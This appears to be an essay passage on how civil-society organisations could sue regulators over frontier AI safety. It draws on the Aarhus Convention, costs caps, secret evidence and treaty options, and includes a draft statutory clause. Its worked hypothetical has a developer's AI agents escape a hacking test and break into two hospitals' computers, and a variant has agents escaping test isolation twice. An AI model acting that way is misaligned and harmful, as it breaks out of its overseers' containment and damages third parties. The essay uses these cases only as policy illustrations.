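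A duty to act gives a court more to enforce. Ireland's climate act requires public bodies to act consistently with national climate plans as far as practicable. *Wind farm developer Coolglass awarded 50% of legal costs* (Gallagher, 2026) reports that the Irish Supreme Court described such obligations as "real, effective and, if necessary, enforceable", even against bodies not normally concerned with climate change. The claimant was a wind farm developer, and it won only a fresh decision on its planning application. Still, a similar AI duty could bind a health or energy regulator not normally concerned with AI.

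Human rights law can also apply to the legislature. In *KlimaSeniorinnen*, the European Court of Human Rights said that the state's primary duty is to adopt and effectively apply regulations that can mitigate climate change. That duty covers failures to legislate, implement and enforce, but an organisation that relies on it must first pass the Court's standing test for associations and show that the danger engages someone's rights.

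| Basis of the claim | What the organisation has to prove | What it can usually win |
|---|---|---|
| A power to act | The regulator misread the law, ignored something essential or refused irrationally | A new decision, which may be another refusal |
| A duty to consider | The regulator did not properly consider a matter that the law lists | A new decision that takes the matter into account |
| A duty to act | The conditions for the duty were met and the regulator did not act | An order to act |
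| A human-rights duty | Rights were at risk and the state had no adequate system, or did not apply it | A finding of violation, with the state choosing most of the remedy |

An AI statute should require the regulator to act on a few kinds of serious event that a court can identify, and otherwise let the regulator set its own priorities. If every minor complaint created a duty to act, organisations could tie up the regulator's staff with trivial breaches while a serious one went unnoticed. To address failures to implement it, the statute should set a deadline for ministers to make each necessary rule.

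Failures to legislate are harder to cover. A statute cannot sensibly let a judge order parliament to pass another statute. It could, however, require a minister to report every year on whether existing law controls the risks from frontier AI and, if not, what the government intends to do. An organisation could sue if the minister produced no report or ignored the main evidence. Parliament could still do nothing, but the government would have to explain the inaction in public.

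The statute must also cover cases where a regulator doesn't respond. When the Swiss women first wrote to their authorities in 2016, they used a provision of Swiss administrative law that lets people request a formal decision about official conduct, including omissions. Such a request turns an open-ended failure to act into something a court can review. An AI statute should also set a deadline for answering these requests and treat a missed deadline as a refusal. Otherwise, a regulator could avoid the courts by never answering.

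### How closely judges should look

The lightest form of review covers only procedure. The judge checks whether the regulator answered in time, consulted the people it had to consult and considered the evidence. Judges need little technical knowledge for this, and they leave policy to the regulator. But if a regulator followed the procedure and then decided to do nothing about a dangerous model, a challenge to that decision would fail.

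Under full review, the judge decides afresh whether the model is safe enough. This would catch bad decisions that followed a good procedure, but it would work poorly for frontier AI. Suppose the regulator's experts put the chance of a serious cyberattack at 1 in 1,000 a year, and the organisation's experts put it at 1 in 50. Both estimates would rest largely on judgment. A judge who could choose between them would still have no agreed limit on AI risk to apply, and would have to set one after hearing only two sides.

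Reasonableness review, the usual approach in English law, falls between the two. The judge asks whether a sensible regulator could have reached the decision on the evidence. Its effect depends on how willing judges are to examine technical reasoning. In *Global Feedback*, for example, the government had used two sources on emissions from beef. Australian production was more polluting than British production in one source and less polluting in the other, so the government concluded that the data were too inconsistent for a meaningful assessment. The charity replied that the sources could not be compared, because one covered beef and dairy herds and the other only dairy herds. No court has yet decided whether the charity was right.

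A similar argument could easily arise over AI. A regulator might say that it could not tell whether a model was dangerous because two tests had given conflicting results. If the model had internet access in only one test, the results would not conflict. A judge who deferred to experts on everything technical would miss this, although she could understand it without knowing how to program.

How closely courts review a decision should therefore depend on the question. Judges should decide for themselves what the law means and whether a past event happened, since they do both in ordinary cases. On predictions about a model's future behaviour, they should check whether the regulator obtained the information it reasonably needed, answered serious evidence against its view and reached a conclusion that follows from its reasons. This approach would have given TestBioTech a better chance than the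 manifest error test did, because the Commission would have had to explain why its answer about the soybean's composition was adequate.

The legislature can make a regulator's duty to act easier for courts to assess by tying it to specific events. A court can check logs to decide whether a model entered a computer system without permission, whereas deciding whether a model poses an "unacceptable risk" would require it to resolve a dispute about probabilities. Duties tied to events miss dangers that have not yet produced one, so a statute will also need some duties based on risk.

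### A draft clause

The following draft puts these choices together. It leaves costs, secret evidence and urgent orders to separate provisions.

1. If the regulator has credible evidence that a frontier AI model has entered a computer system without permission, it must investigate. If it confirms the entry, it must order the developer to take measures to prevent a recurrence, unless it publishes reasons for finding that the developer has already taken them.
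2. Anyone whom a breach of AI safety law affects, and any recognised organisation, may ask the responsible authority in writing to remedy the breach. This includes the authority's own failure to enforce the law or to make rules that the law requires. A recognised organisation need not show that anyone has suffered harm.
3. "AI safety law" means any provision, in whatever enactment, that protects the public from harm and sets conditions on how anyone develops, tests, secures, releases or uses a frontier AI model, or requires an authority to supervise these activities. It includes any standard or policy that such a provision requires an authority to apply.
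4. A recognised organisation is a non-profit legal person that has worked for at least one year towards a stated purpose relevant to the harm, and that publishes its accounts and its large donors. AI developers must not have provided more than a tenth of its income over the past two years or have any control over its lawsuit. It needs no minimum number of members.
5. The authority must answer with reasons within 12 weeks. If it does not, its silence counts as a refusal. The person or organisation that made the request may challenge a refusal in court within 12 weeks of the answer or, if there was none, of the deadline.
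6. The court decides for itself what the law requires and whether past events happened. On predictions of risk, it decides whether the authority obtained the information it reasonably needed, answered serious contrary evidence and reached a reasonable conclusion.

Without the duty created by paragraph 1, the other paragraphs would give organisations little more than a right to a written reply. The statute would also need to define frontier AI models, probably by a technical threshold that a minister updates.

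### Six hundred members and no answer

Suppose a developer tests a new model's hacking skills, and the agents it runs escape from the test and break into two hospitals' computers. The hospitals restore their systems within a day and announce what happened. An association with 600 members, founded 18 months earlier to protect the public from AI-assisted attacks, sends the announcements to the regulator and asks it to act, but has received no reply after 16 weeks.

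The association first has to show that it is a recognised organisation. The draft sets no minimum size, although the association would have been 1,400 members short under Sweden's old rule. It is old enough under the draft, but would have been six months too young for the EU's internal review. It raises £400,000 a year, £20,000 of it from a developer for testing work. That 5% share is within the limit, provided that the company has no say in the lawsuit. If the money came from a competitor of the developer in the case, the judge would probably want to see the contract.

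The next question is whether anyone has broken AI safety law. The ban on unauthorised access may apply to the developer, but establishing this could involve a long argument about whether a company intends what its agents do. The association does not need to win that argument, because paragraph 1 requires the regulator to investigate, and a regulator that breaks a duty to supervise a developer has itself broken AI safety law.

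The regulator had 12 weeks to answer and did not, so its silence has counted as a refusal for the past four weeks. The association has eight weeks left to sue.

In court, the judge decides for herself whether the regulator had credible evidence of a break-in. Two public announcements by the hospitals should be enough. Being short of staff or talking to the developer informally is not a defence to a duty to investigate, though either might affect how much time the judge allows the regulator. The regulator might argue that the developer had fixed the fault, but it has published no reasons for thinking so.

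The association should win. The judge would order the regulator to investigate by a fixed date. If the regulator confirmed the break-in, the judge's order would also require it to impose preventive measures or publish its reasons for finding them unnecessary. The regulator, not the judge, would choose the measures, so it might accept better isolation of test computers even if the association wanted the model withdrawn. If the association thought that choice unreasonable, it could bring a second case, but the judge would be more cautious because the association would then be arguing about a prediction.

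Now suppose the country has no AI statute, so the draft clause does not exist and no regulator has a duty to investigate. In England, the association might well have standing for judicial review, but it would have no breach to complain about. It could ask the police to investigate the developer, but they would have wide discretion to decline. After trying the national courts, it could also complain in Strasbourg that the state had no system for controlling a dangerous activity. The attacks on the two hospitals would be better evidence than a theory about future models, especially if patients had missed treatment. The association's 600 members would matter more in Strasbourg than under the draft clause, because it would have to show that it represented people at risk.

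If the statute exists but paragraph 1 only says that the regulator "may" investigate, the association can still make its request and challenge the silence. The judge can require a proper answer, since the regulator must at least consider whether to use its power. The regulator could then reply that it had limited staff and regarded another developer as more dangerous. If that was true and the regulator had looked at the evidence, the association would probably lose. The association might win if the regulator had misunderstood its powers or gave no intelligible reason for ignoring an attack on hospitals. Even then, the regulator would probably only have to decide again.

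Finally, suppose the developer's report shows that the agents escaped from the test computer twice, but engineers stopped them before they reached an outside system. The association still has standing, because the draft does not require harm. But its claim fails under paragraph 1, which applies only when a model has entered a system without permission. To succeed, it would need another rule, such as one requiring developers to isolate agents during hacking tests, and a duty on the regulator to enforce that rule.

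A drafter could widen paragraph 1 to cover a model that "is likely to" enter outside systems. The association could then act before any hospital lost its computers, but it would have to persuade a judge that the regulator's estimate of the likelihood was unreasonable. A rule about escapes from a test environment would avoid much of that difficulty, because an escape is a past event that can be proved from the developer's logs. An escape also happens before anyone outside is harmed.

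## Costs, secret evidence, urgent orders and compliance

The association in the hospital case has a good claim but may never bring it, because it might owe more than it could pay if it lost. And if the case took three years, the developer would have replaced the model well before the ruling. Article 9(4) of the Aarhus Convention addresses both problems by requiring procedures to be fair, equitable, timely and "not prohibitively expensive", and to provide adequate and effective remedies, including injunctions where appropriate. Article 9(5) is weaker, since it requires states to tell the public about these procedures but only to "consider" helping people who cannot afford them.

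### An £88,100 bill

The leading case on costs began when David Edwards challenged the permit for a cement works in Rugby, England, arguing that the project should have had an environmental impact assessment. He had legal aid, but dropped the case on the last day of the Court of Appeal hearing. Another objector, Lilian Pallikaropoulos, took it over without legal aid. The Court of Appeal limited her liability for the other side's costs to £2,000, and she lost. She appealed to the House of Lords, then the country's highest court, which refused to set a limit and made her put up £25,000 as security. She lost again in 2008, and her opponents sent in bills of £55,810 and £32,290.

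The UK Supreme Court asked the EU's Court of Justice (CJEU) when legal costs become prohibitive. The CJEU held in *Judgment of the Court (Fourth Chamber), 11 April 2013* (2013) that the cost of a case must neither exceed the claimant's means nor be objectively unreasonable. Even a wealthy claimant can therefore object to an excessive bill. National judges must count everything the claimant has to pay, including her own lawyers. They may also consider her chances of success, the complexity of the law, what is at stake for her and for the environment, and whether the claim is frivolous. The same rules apply on appeal. Pallikaropoulos had continued her case despite the financial risk, but the court held that this alone did not prove she could afford the costs.

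The Supreme Court ordered her to pay £25,000 that December, more than five years after the original costs order. A test with so many factors is fair to the individual, but she may not know what she risks paying until the case is over. According to the journal article *‘Not Prohibitively Expensive’ Under the Aarhus Convention Article 9(4)*, costs can breach the Convention by being unforeseeable as well as excessive.

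### What a cap is worth

England and Wales introduced fixed caps on costs in Aarhus claims in April 2013. Under the court rules published by the Ministry of Justice, an individual who loses normally pays at most £5,000 towards the other side's costs, and an organisation at most £10,000. A public authority that loses pays at most £35,000. Claimants must file a statement of their finances, and either side can ask the judge to change the limits.

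Suppose the association spends £40,000 on its own lawyers (an invented figure) and the other side's costs equal the two bills in *Edwards*, which totalled £88,100.

| | Cost to the association if it loses | Cost to the association if it wins |
|---|---|---|
| No cap | £128,100 | Probably a few thousand pounds, because judges rarely award a winner all its costs |
| Current caps | £50,000 | At least £5,000 |

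The association raises £400,000 a year, so losing would cost it almost a third of its income without a cap and an eighth with one. This comparison somewhat overstates the cap's benefit, because the *Edwards* bills were for an appeal to the highest court and no costs officer had yet reduced them, while the fixed caps generally apply only to the first court. On appeal, *The Civil Procedure Rules 1998* (1998) require judges to limit costs that would otherwise be prohibitive, but give no figure.

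An organisation can also owe the full £10,000 without getting a full hearing. The countryside charity CPRE argued that the cap was meant for cases that fail after a substantial hearing. Local Government Lawyer's *Aarhus cost cap applies at all stages of environmental claims* reports that the Court of Appeal disagreed and called the sum "arbitrary". Organisations that sue together each face a separate cap, so four of them risk £40,000. The Compliance Committee sees no basis for this rule when the organisations all make the same argument. The Ministry of Justice's *Access to Justice in relation to the Aarhus Convention* (2024) suggested a joint cap of £15,000 for two organisations.

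The government plans to change the caps. In March 2026 it accepted a nuclear regulation taskforce's proposals, which Burges Salmon's *The reform of the planning judicial review system* (2026) sets out. The caps would rise with inflation and double at each stage of a case. If they went from £10,000 to £20,000 to £40,000, an organisation that lost in three courts could owe £70,000. A group that raised money from the public would face a cap of 70% of the amount raised, so one that had collected £60,000 could owe £42,000 and have £18,000 left for its own lawyers. One proposal would help claimants by making the authority's cap at least five times the claimant's, so an organisation with a £10,000 cap could recover up to £50,000 if it won.

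The UK's changes to its environmental legal-cost rules are due by the end of 2027, according to EconoTimes' *UK Sets 2027 Deadline for Environmental Legal-Cost Rule Changes* (2026). Adjusting the caps for inflation is reasonable, since £10,000 in 2013 would be roughly £14,000 today. The crowdfunding rule is harder to defend, because it would take the most from the groups with the most donors. An earlier review by Lord Banner, a planning barrister, recommended no change to the default caps, according to a ministerial answer in Parallel Parliament's *Planning*.

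An AI safety group would not get the Aarhus costs caps. Estates Gazette explains that, after *Global Feedback*, they apply only if the challenge concerns law or policy directly relating to the environment. The group could seek a costs capping order under the Criminal Justice and Courts Act 2015, which covers judicial reviews in the public interest, but a judge can make one only after giving permission for the claim to proceed, so the group would risk uncapped costs until then. An AI statute should therefore set its own cap, shared by all the organisations that make the same argument.

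Successful claimants also need protection from costs, especially in AI cases, where experts may cost more than lawyers. Ireland shows how a government can discourage lawsuits by paying winners less. Public bodies there used to pay a successful claimant's legal costs, but since 18 May 2026 a scale has limited what claimants can recover in Aarhus cases. The Irish Times' *Law to slash fees in environmental court cases comes into effect* (2026) reports that the consultation version capped fees at between €40,897 and €65,805 and ministers later added separate rates for complex cases. An Taisce, a heritage and environmental charity, says that correcting an unlawful decision could now cost the winner more than €100,000. The justice minister, Jim O'Callaghan, calls the fees "generous" and expects claimants to drop their weaker arguments, according to The Irish Times' *Environmental protection will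 not be harmed by new rules on legal fees* (2026).

An Taisce and Friends of the Irish Environment have challenged the scale in court, according to The Irish Times' *Environmental groups take challenge to legal costs caps in successful cases* (2026). *Edwards* gives them a good argument because it requires judges to consider all the costs a claimant bears, not just what she must pay her opponent.

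### Three years for a case, three weeks for a model

In August 2023, GLAN and CAN Europe asked the European Commission to review its emission allocations, and they got a judgment in September 2026. A wait of about three years is not unusual. In England, a new law gives developers extra time to start building when someone challenges their planning permission: one year if the case goes to the High Court, another for the Court of Appeal and two more for the Supreme Court. These extensions roughly indicate how long Parliament expects such cases to last.

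AI companies release models much faster. Anthropic released Claude Fable 5.1 on 1 September 2026 (9to5Mac, *Anthropic upgrades Claude with new Fable 5.1 model*) and Claude Opus 5.5 on 22 September (Reuters, *Anthropic unveils Claude Opus 5.5*). These belong to different product lines, and a new model does not always replace the last one. Still, a judgment about one model will usually come after its successors are in use.

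Austria has a similar problem with wildlife. Its provinces often allow hunters to shoot strictly protected animals under short-term regulations. According to ÖKOBÜRO's *Aarhus-Konvention* (2026), a press release from an alliance of 21 environmental organisations, these regulations can expire before any court has ruled on them. An AI statute should let a case continue after the developer has replaced the model, as long as the regulator's failure could happen again. The hospital association's complaint could then continue because it concerns how the company isolates its agents during tests, and the company will test the next model too.

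The draft clause is too slow for emergencies. It gives the authority 12 weeks to answer and the association another 12 to sue, so almost six months could pass before a judge saw the case. An organisation with evidence of immediate danger should be able to go to court at once.

The time limit for suing also needs a sensible starting point. In England it runs from the date of the decision, but in a planning case the Compliance Committee has recommended that it run from when the public learns of the decision. The starting point matters more for AI, because a regulator might privately tell a developer that it will take no action.

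### Orders before judgment

A judge can make an interim order, which lasts until she decides the case. Environmental claimants use these orders, for instance, to stop a company from felling a wood before the court rules on whether the felling is lawful. The judge normally asks whether the claim is serious and whether making the order would do more harm than refusing it.

In the hospital case, she could order the developer to keep its logs, which might otherwise disappear, and to disconnect its agents from the internet during hacking tests. Both orders would place little burden on the developer and are easy to reverse. Delaying a release would be a far greater burden, so she would want better evidence before ordering it. Switching off a model already in use could harm people who depend on it. No order can retrieve a model's weights once the developer has published them.

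Most claims under the draft would be against a regulator that had done nothing, which makes interim relief awkward because there is no decision, such as a permit, for a judge to suspend. The judge could order the regulator to start investigating, but that is nearly everything the association wants from the case, and judges are reluctant to grant it before hearing both sides in full. It would usually be better to hear the whole case within a few weeks.

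Financial risk can also prevent an organisation from seeking an interim order. English judges may require a cross-undertaking in damages, a promise to compensate the other side if the order turns out to have been wrong. If a model earned its developer £1 million a day (an invented figure), a 30-day delay could cost the organisation £30 million, which the cap on legal costs would not cover. The Compliance Committee has criticised the UK because claimants cannot tell in advance whether a judge will require such a promise, or for how much. It asked the government for figures, and in 2024 the Ministry of Justice was seeking them from the public. An AI statute could exempt recognised organisations from the promise if the order is short, perhaps four weeks, and only keeps people safe until the hearing.

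### What an authority may keep secret

Article 4 of the Aarhus Convention lets authorities withhold information under listed exceptions, which they must interpret narrowly. If only part of a document is confidential, they must release the rest. Even so, several of the exceptions would cause problems in an AI treaty that copied them.

The exceptions for national defence and public security could cover a great deal of information, and the exception for commercial confidentiality could cover most of what a developer knows about its model. The tannery in the earlier example could not use the confidentiality exception to hide its emissions, but AI has no obvious equivalent of emissions. A drafter would have to name one, such as incident reports and safety test results.

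Perhaps the most damaging exception is a less familiar one, which lets an authority withhold information that someone supplied voluntarily, if the supplier objects to its release and could not have been legally compelled to provide it. The UK's AI Security Institute tests models that companies submit without any statutory duty. If an AI treaty included this exception, a company could probably stop the institute from releasing much of what it had learned. The remedy is to give the regulator a legal power to demand the information, because the exception would then not apply even if the company had handed it over willingly.

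The Convention's exception allowing authorities to withhold the locations of rare species' breeding sites would be worth copying. Collectors could use that information to destroy what the law protects. Similarly, a report explaining how to bypass a model's safeguards could help people cause the harm that regulation is meant to prevent. The regulator should be able to withhold the method but disclose that testers found one.

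In *Aarhus Convention*, a 2026 article for the European Environmental Bureau, a network of environmental groups, Martins says that authorities abuse these grounds. She says officials routinely refuse requests about the water and energy use of data centres, usually citing security or competition, but she gives no figures.

### Secret evidence in court

Once a case starts, a judge can let some people see documents that the public cannot. For trade secrets, English courts use a confidentiality ring, in which named lawyers and experts read the documents and promise not to pass them on. This works well when the association's lawyers can argue the point without their client, but less well if they need the association's engineers to explain a log file, because a developer will object to letting its critics see how its systems work.

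In national security cases, the Justice and Security Act 2013 allows an English court to consider sensitive material at a closed hearing, without the claimant or its lawyers. A security-cleared lawyer, called a special advocate, represents the claimant's interests there. After reading the material, the advocate generally needs the court's permission to discuss the case with the claimant. The advocate might therefore read that a model was isolated during a test and not know to ask about a connection that experts would suspect.

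A court-appointed expert could ask that question. Judges in France and Germany often appoint experts, while English judges usually rely on experts hired by the parties. An independent expert could inspect the developer's systems and report to the court without giving anyone a copy of the data. Finding one would be difficult, because many of the people who understand frontier models work for a developer, have worked for one, or hope to do so.

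An AI claimant would seldom need a model's weights or its training data. The association in the hospital case would need much less.

| Document | What it could show | Likely objection | Possible solution |
|---|---|---|---|
| The regulator's correspondence with the developer | What the regulator knew, and when | It would harm an investigation | The judge reads it and releases the relevant parts |
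| Logs of what the agents did | Whether they entered the hospitals' systems | Trade secrets, and weaknesses in the hospitals' security | A court-appointed expert inspects them |
| The plan for the hacking test | Whether the developer isolated the agents | Trade secrets | A confidentiality ring |
| An intelligence agency's assessment of the attack | Whether the danger continues | National security | A closed hearing |

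The association could win the first stage without secret documents, because the hospitals' public announcements would be enough to trigger the duty to investigate. It would need them if it later argued that the regulator had accepted inadequate safeguards.

### Complaining to the Compliance Committee

If a country's costs rules or secrecy laws make the right useless, its own courts may be unable to help. Anyone can then complain to the Aarhus Convention's Compliance Committee, for free and without being a citizen of the country concerned. The committee can also start a review after a submission from a party about itself or another party, a referral from the Convention's secretariat, or a request from the Meeting of the Parties, but these routes are rarely used. *Policy Approaches to Compliance with the Aarhus Convention*, a literature review, reports that the public had brought 188 of the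 committee's 195 cases by October 2021. Non-governmental organisations had sent 60% of the public's complaints.

The committee first checks whether a complaint is admissible and whether the complainant could reasonably have used the national courts. The government then has up to five months to respond. After hearing both sides, usually in person, the committee sends them its draft findings and considers their comments. The final findings go to the Meeting of the Parties, where governments decide whether to endorse them.

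The Convention calls for a compliance procedure that is "non-confrontational, non-judicial and consultative". Governments do not face fines, and the toughest sanction is to suspend a party's special rights and privileges under the treaty. The parties did this to Belarus in 2021, after it dissolved an anti-nuclear organisation. Belarus left the Convention the next year.

For decades, though, governments had almost routinely endorsed the committee's findings. The United Kingdom broke with this practice at the meeting in Geneva in November 2025. A year earlier, its justice ministry had acknowledged a breach over costs and other matters, and on 29 May 2025 a minister wrote to the committee about how England and Wales would comply, according to Parallel Parliament's *Aarhus Convention*. Before the meeting, the government warned that it would reject findings about its failure to consult the public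 on draft environmental legislation. On the morning of the meeting, it said it would also reject those on the cost of going to court.

It went further, Day recounts, and proposed that the parties postpone the findings against every country until their next meeting, four years later. The committee's chair, Áine Ryall, and Eleanor Sharpston, the former Advocate General, who now sits on the committee, felt obliged to remind governments about the rule of law. Sharpston objected that states change rules for the future and do not "retrofit them". The proposal failed, but it was a serious warning for anyone designing an AI treaty, because it came from a country with a long tradition of environmental litigation and could have held up dozens of other people's complaints.

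The committee is also short of money. Its members are volunteers with a record caseload, and Martins writes that complaints can take years. The Convention depends on voluntary contributions, which have fallen short. She reports that most governments were still not paying what they owed when they discussed the matter in 2026, and she believes that some withhold money to weaken a committee that criticises them. She may be right, but the whole UN is short of funds, so the shortfall does not prove it. A committee on AI would be more secure with compulsory contributions, and would need a budget for technical staff.

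Within the EU, the Commission can enforce access to justice more strongly than the committee because it can threaten governments with fines, but it is not faster. It opened proceedings against Austria in 2014 over public access to the courts in environmental cases. Twelve years later, around the beginning of June 2026, it sent Austria another formal warning, according to ÖKOBÜRO, which helped to start the proceedings. The Commission objected that people could not effectively challenge regulations and that courts offered too little interim protection for strictly protected species. If Austria does not comply, the Commission can take it to the Court of Justice, which can eventually impose fines.

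### Do these lawsuits flood the courts?

Governments that restrict such lawsuits say there are too many of them. Jack Chambers, the Irish minister for public expenditure, warned that the growing number of judicial reviews could paralyse infrastructure. The Irish Times' *Tide turning for judicial reviews on planning* (2026) points out that his government then took 19 months to bring in fee limits that parliament had already authorised. Ireland's Law Society represents solicitors, who earn fees from these cases, but it made a fair point when it replied that ministers had offered no evidence that lawsuits caused the delays. It blamed other factors, including shortages of electricity and water infrastructure.

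Environmental associations in Germany brought few lawsuits between 2013 and 2016, about 35 a year in a country of more than 80 million people, according to a count made for the government's environmental advisory council. Nearly half succeeded at least in part, a far higher rate than for administrative lawsuits in general. Associations have little money and a reputation to protect, so they tend to choose strong cases. The success rate might therefore fall if suing became much cheaper.

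The British figures are less favourable to claimants, though they cover very few cases. Solicitor News' *Judicial reviews delaying UK nuclear projects, PM taskforce warns* reports that two nuclear projects had faced seven judicial reviews between them, of which six had failed and one was pending. The government complains more about the consequences of such challenges than about their number. Sackman (2026), in *Aarhus Convention*, a justice minister's written answer to Parliament, refers to "a small number of unmeritorious legal challenges".

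But a single case can be very expensive. The nuclear taskforce estimated that judicial reviews had directly cost some large road projects between £60 million and £120 million each. An organisation that risks £10,000 can therefore impose costs thousands of times larger on taxpayers, even if it loses. The UK government also complains of opponents who repeat the same objection at each stage of approval.

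Higher caps would do little about this imbalance. A rich landowner who wanted to delay a power station would risk £20,000 as readily as £10,000, while a small charity with a good case might give up. Judges can tell the two apart far better by looking at the merits early. Since February 2026, a claimant in England whose challenge to a major infrastructure project is "totally without merit" can no longer take it to the Court of Appeal. A judge first used the new rule against a parish council that opposed a solar farm. Ministers are also considering a "challenge window" or votes in Parliament to protect important projects, but lawyers warn that these could cause more delay, according to Law360's *Infrastructure Judicial Review Overhaul Risks Legal Delays*.

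An early check on the merits would suit AI cases too. A judge could decide within a month whether the organisation had an arguable claim, and dismiss the case if it did not. The lawsuit would not stop anyone from releasing a model, because only an interim order could do that. Investors might still hold back while a case was pending, as they do with power stations, but a three-week wait for a ruling would cost them much less than a three-year one.

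## Choosing between a treaty, an EU law and a domestic statute

A right to sue helps only if it binds a government that can restrain the developers, which are mainly American and Chinese. A legislature or a treaty conference could adopt something like the draft clause, but the instrument chosen would determine which authorities had to obey it, how soon, and whether it affected those companies.

### Proposals so far

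Nathalie Smuha, a law scholar at KU Leuven, has proposed borrowing from Aarhus for AI. *Beyond the individual* (Smuha, 2021) distinguishes harm to society from harm to individuals and groups. If the police use a biased facial recognition system, for example, the people it misidentifies suffer, but everyone else also has an interest in living in a society that treats its citizens equally. Individuals rarely defend that interest in court. Cost deters them, and they may not know that the system exists or may have consented to its use in return for some personal benefit.

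Smuha's remedy includes a "societal" right of access to justice. Any member of society could challenge a public decision on AI that skipped an impact assessment or public participation, or that broke AI law, without showing individual or collective harm. This is wider than Aarhus, which lets states set criteria for who can sue under Article 9(3). But Smuha was writing about equality, democracy and the rule of law, and mostly about governments' own use of AI. Her right would cover a regulator's decision to approve a model, but it would have to be extended to cover a company's decision to train one, because that is not a public decision.

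Other writers have suggested different routes. Bajgar and Horenovsky (2022), in *Negative Human Rights as a Basis for Long-term AI Safety and Regulation*, want an international system of adjudication to decide whether an AI system's behaviour respects rights such as the right to life. *Artificial Intelligence and Aggregate Litigation* (2026) argues for class actions, which combine claims that many people already have individually. Whittaker and Weaver (2025), in *Dawn of a new information frontier?*, connect Aarhus with AI, but they write about access to environmental information.

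A detailed proposal for a citizen suit over frontier AI is harder to find. American states differ on whether to allow private lawsuits under their other AI laws. According to *Class action risks from new AI and consumer protection laws*, a note by the law firm Frankfurt Kurnit, Colorado's AI act expressly prohibited them. Maine's chatbot law does not say who may sue, but it treats a breach as an unfair trade practice, which may invite private claims.

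### What changed when the model reached Latin America

A new treaty on access to justice for AI would need governments outside Europe to accept an idea that developed largely within it. They have done so once, in March 2018, when Latin American and Caribbean governments adopted the Escazú Agreement. Barritt and Leino-Sandberg call it the sister treaty of Aarhus, because both carry out Principle 10 of the Rio Declaration. It needed eleven ratifications to enter into force, which it did in April 2021.

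Article 9(3) of Aarhus gives a right to sue only over breaches of environmental law, whereas Article 8 of Escazú also covers any decision, action or omission that could harm the environment. Under the Escazú wording, the charity in *Global Feedback* could have argued that more emissions from beef were enough to bring a claim, whatever the purpose of the customs statute. Escazú also calls for broad standing in defence of the environment. Both provisions operate within the framework of domestic legislation, so a government can still limit the rights they give.

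Escazú also requires parties, where appropriate, to make environmental damage easier to prove, for instance by reversing the burden of proof or placing it on whoever is better able to produce the evidence. An AI treaty should copy this, because a developer can produce its test logs far more easily than an association can reconstruct them. Another provision obliges states to protect environmental defenders, who face murder and threats in parts of the region. The closest equivalent in AI would be protection for whistleblowers and outside researchers.

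The legal history of Latin America and the Caribbean made the Escazú Agreement easier to reach. Brazil and Colombia, for example, already had constitutional actions that citizens could bring in the public interest, so many of the negotiators were familiar with broad standing. Even so, the parliament of Costa Rica, where the agreement was adopted, shelved ratification in 2023. Membership is open only to the region's 33 countries, none of which hosts a leading frontier developer.

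An AI treaty modelled on Escazú could probably enter into force within a few years if it required few ratifications. It would still have some value without the United States and China, because the United Kingdom, where Google DeepMind has its headquarters, could join, and so could countries that only import models. Their regulators can set conditions on the models that hospitals and banks use, and organisations could sue if those regulators neglected their duties.

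### Building on a treaty that already exists

Governments could instead add a protocol to the Council of Europe's Framework Convention on AI, whose remedies currently depend on national law. The relevant countries helped negotiate that convention. Courthouse News reports that the negotiators came from the Council's 46 member states, the EU and 11 other states, including the United States.

But the parent treaty was still not in force in September 2026, and only the EU had ratified it, according to Portfolio's *Aláírni könnyű, betartani már nehezebb* (2026), a Hungarian article on an analysis by the lawyer Mujib Jimoh. The United States and the United Kingdom had only signed it. Jimoh calls the convention "expressive hard law" because it has the form of a binding treaty but so far mainly lets governments show their support for regulating AI. A state that has only signed must avoid defeating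 the treaty's purpose but doesn't have to carry out its terms.

A protocol that gave organisations a right to sue would require more of these governments than the convention they have been slow to ratify. Its scope would also need to be wider than the convention's, or organisations might not be able to use it to challenge how a regulator supervised a developer's internal tests.

Amending Aarhus would avoid creating a new committee, but the amendment on genetically modified organisms took almost twenty years to enter into force. Changes to the Convention's annexes take effect faster. After twelve months, a change binds every party that has not objected, unless more than a third of the parties object. The parties could therefore fairly quickly add large data centres to the list of activities that require public participation. They could also try to list the training of frontier models, but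 this would extend an environmental treaty far beyond its usual subject and achieve little in countries that require no permit for training.

The Aarhus voting rules also allow the EU and its member states to stop the parties from endorsing a finding against the EU. The parties usually decide by consensus. If that fails, they can act by a three-quarters majority of those present and voting, but the EU and its member states have enough votes to block that majority, as *Balancing EU Autonomy and International Obligations* explains. In 2017 the Council of the EU wanted the parties only to "take note" of the finding that the EU had breached the Convention. The parties could not agree, and they endorsed the finding only in 2021, after the EU had revised its law. An AI treaty could reverse the procedure, so that a committee's findings take effect unless three quarters of the parties vote against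 them.

### A clause in a wider AI safety treaty

If the United States and China signed a treaty to limit dangerous training runs, it could also give civil society organisations a right to sue. The organisations would then have rules to enforce, and the treaty would bind the countries that host the developers.

The right to sue would also be hardest to obtain in a treaty. Governments negotiating over military advantage would want their own inspectors to check compliance, and China would be very unlikely to let independent organisations sue its ministries. If the United States or China refused to sign because of a clause granting this right, the other countries should probably drop it, since limits on dangerous models would protect more people than a right to sue.

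Putting the right in an optional protocol would keep both countries in the main treaty, but they could then decline the protocol. The United States, for example, ratified the International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights in 1992 but did not accept the protocol that allows individual complaints. A more modest clause might survive negotiation. It would let anyone send evidence of a breach to the treaty's secretariat, which would have to publish a reasoned answer. An organisation without access to its own country's courts could at least use this procedure.

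### An EU review procedure for AI decisions

The EU can act without the consent of the United States or China, because the AI Act applies to any company that puts a model on the European market. If the EU gave organisations a right to internal review of the AI Office's decisions and omissions, a group in Dublin could challenge the office's failure to act against a developer in California. The Act would probably still not cover a model that the developer used only in its American laboratories.

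The EU legislature can move fairly fast. The Commission proposed widening the Aarhus Regulation in October 2020, and the main changes were in force a year later. In May 2025, after the Compliance Committee's finding on state aid for Hinkley Point, the Commission went further on its own, amending its implementing rules to let environmental organisations request a review of certain final state aid decisions. It might try the same with its regulation on enforcing the AI Act's model rules, but no committee is pressing it to, and a developer would argue that the Act gives it no power to do so.

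Copying the Aarhus Regulation word for word would be a mistake. The regulation excludes competition matters, and an AI law that similarly excluded enforcement proceedings against companies would leave most of the decisions that matter closed to challenge. The remedy is also weak, because judges can annul only the institution's reply, not the original act. According to *Balancing EU Autonomy and International Obligations*, no request to the Commission has led it to revise or withdraw an act.

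An AI version would therefore need the AI Act to say that the office "must" investigate certain serious events, where it now says "may". The court would also need the power to order an investigation if the office unlawfully refused, because annulling the refusal would only send the organisation back to the same office.

### The American citizen suit

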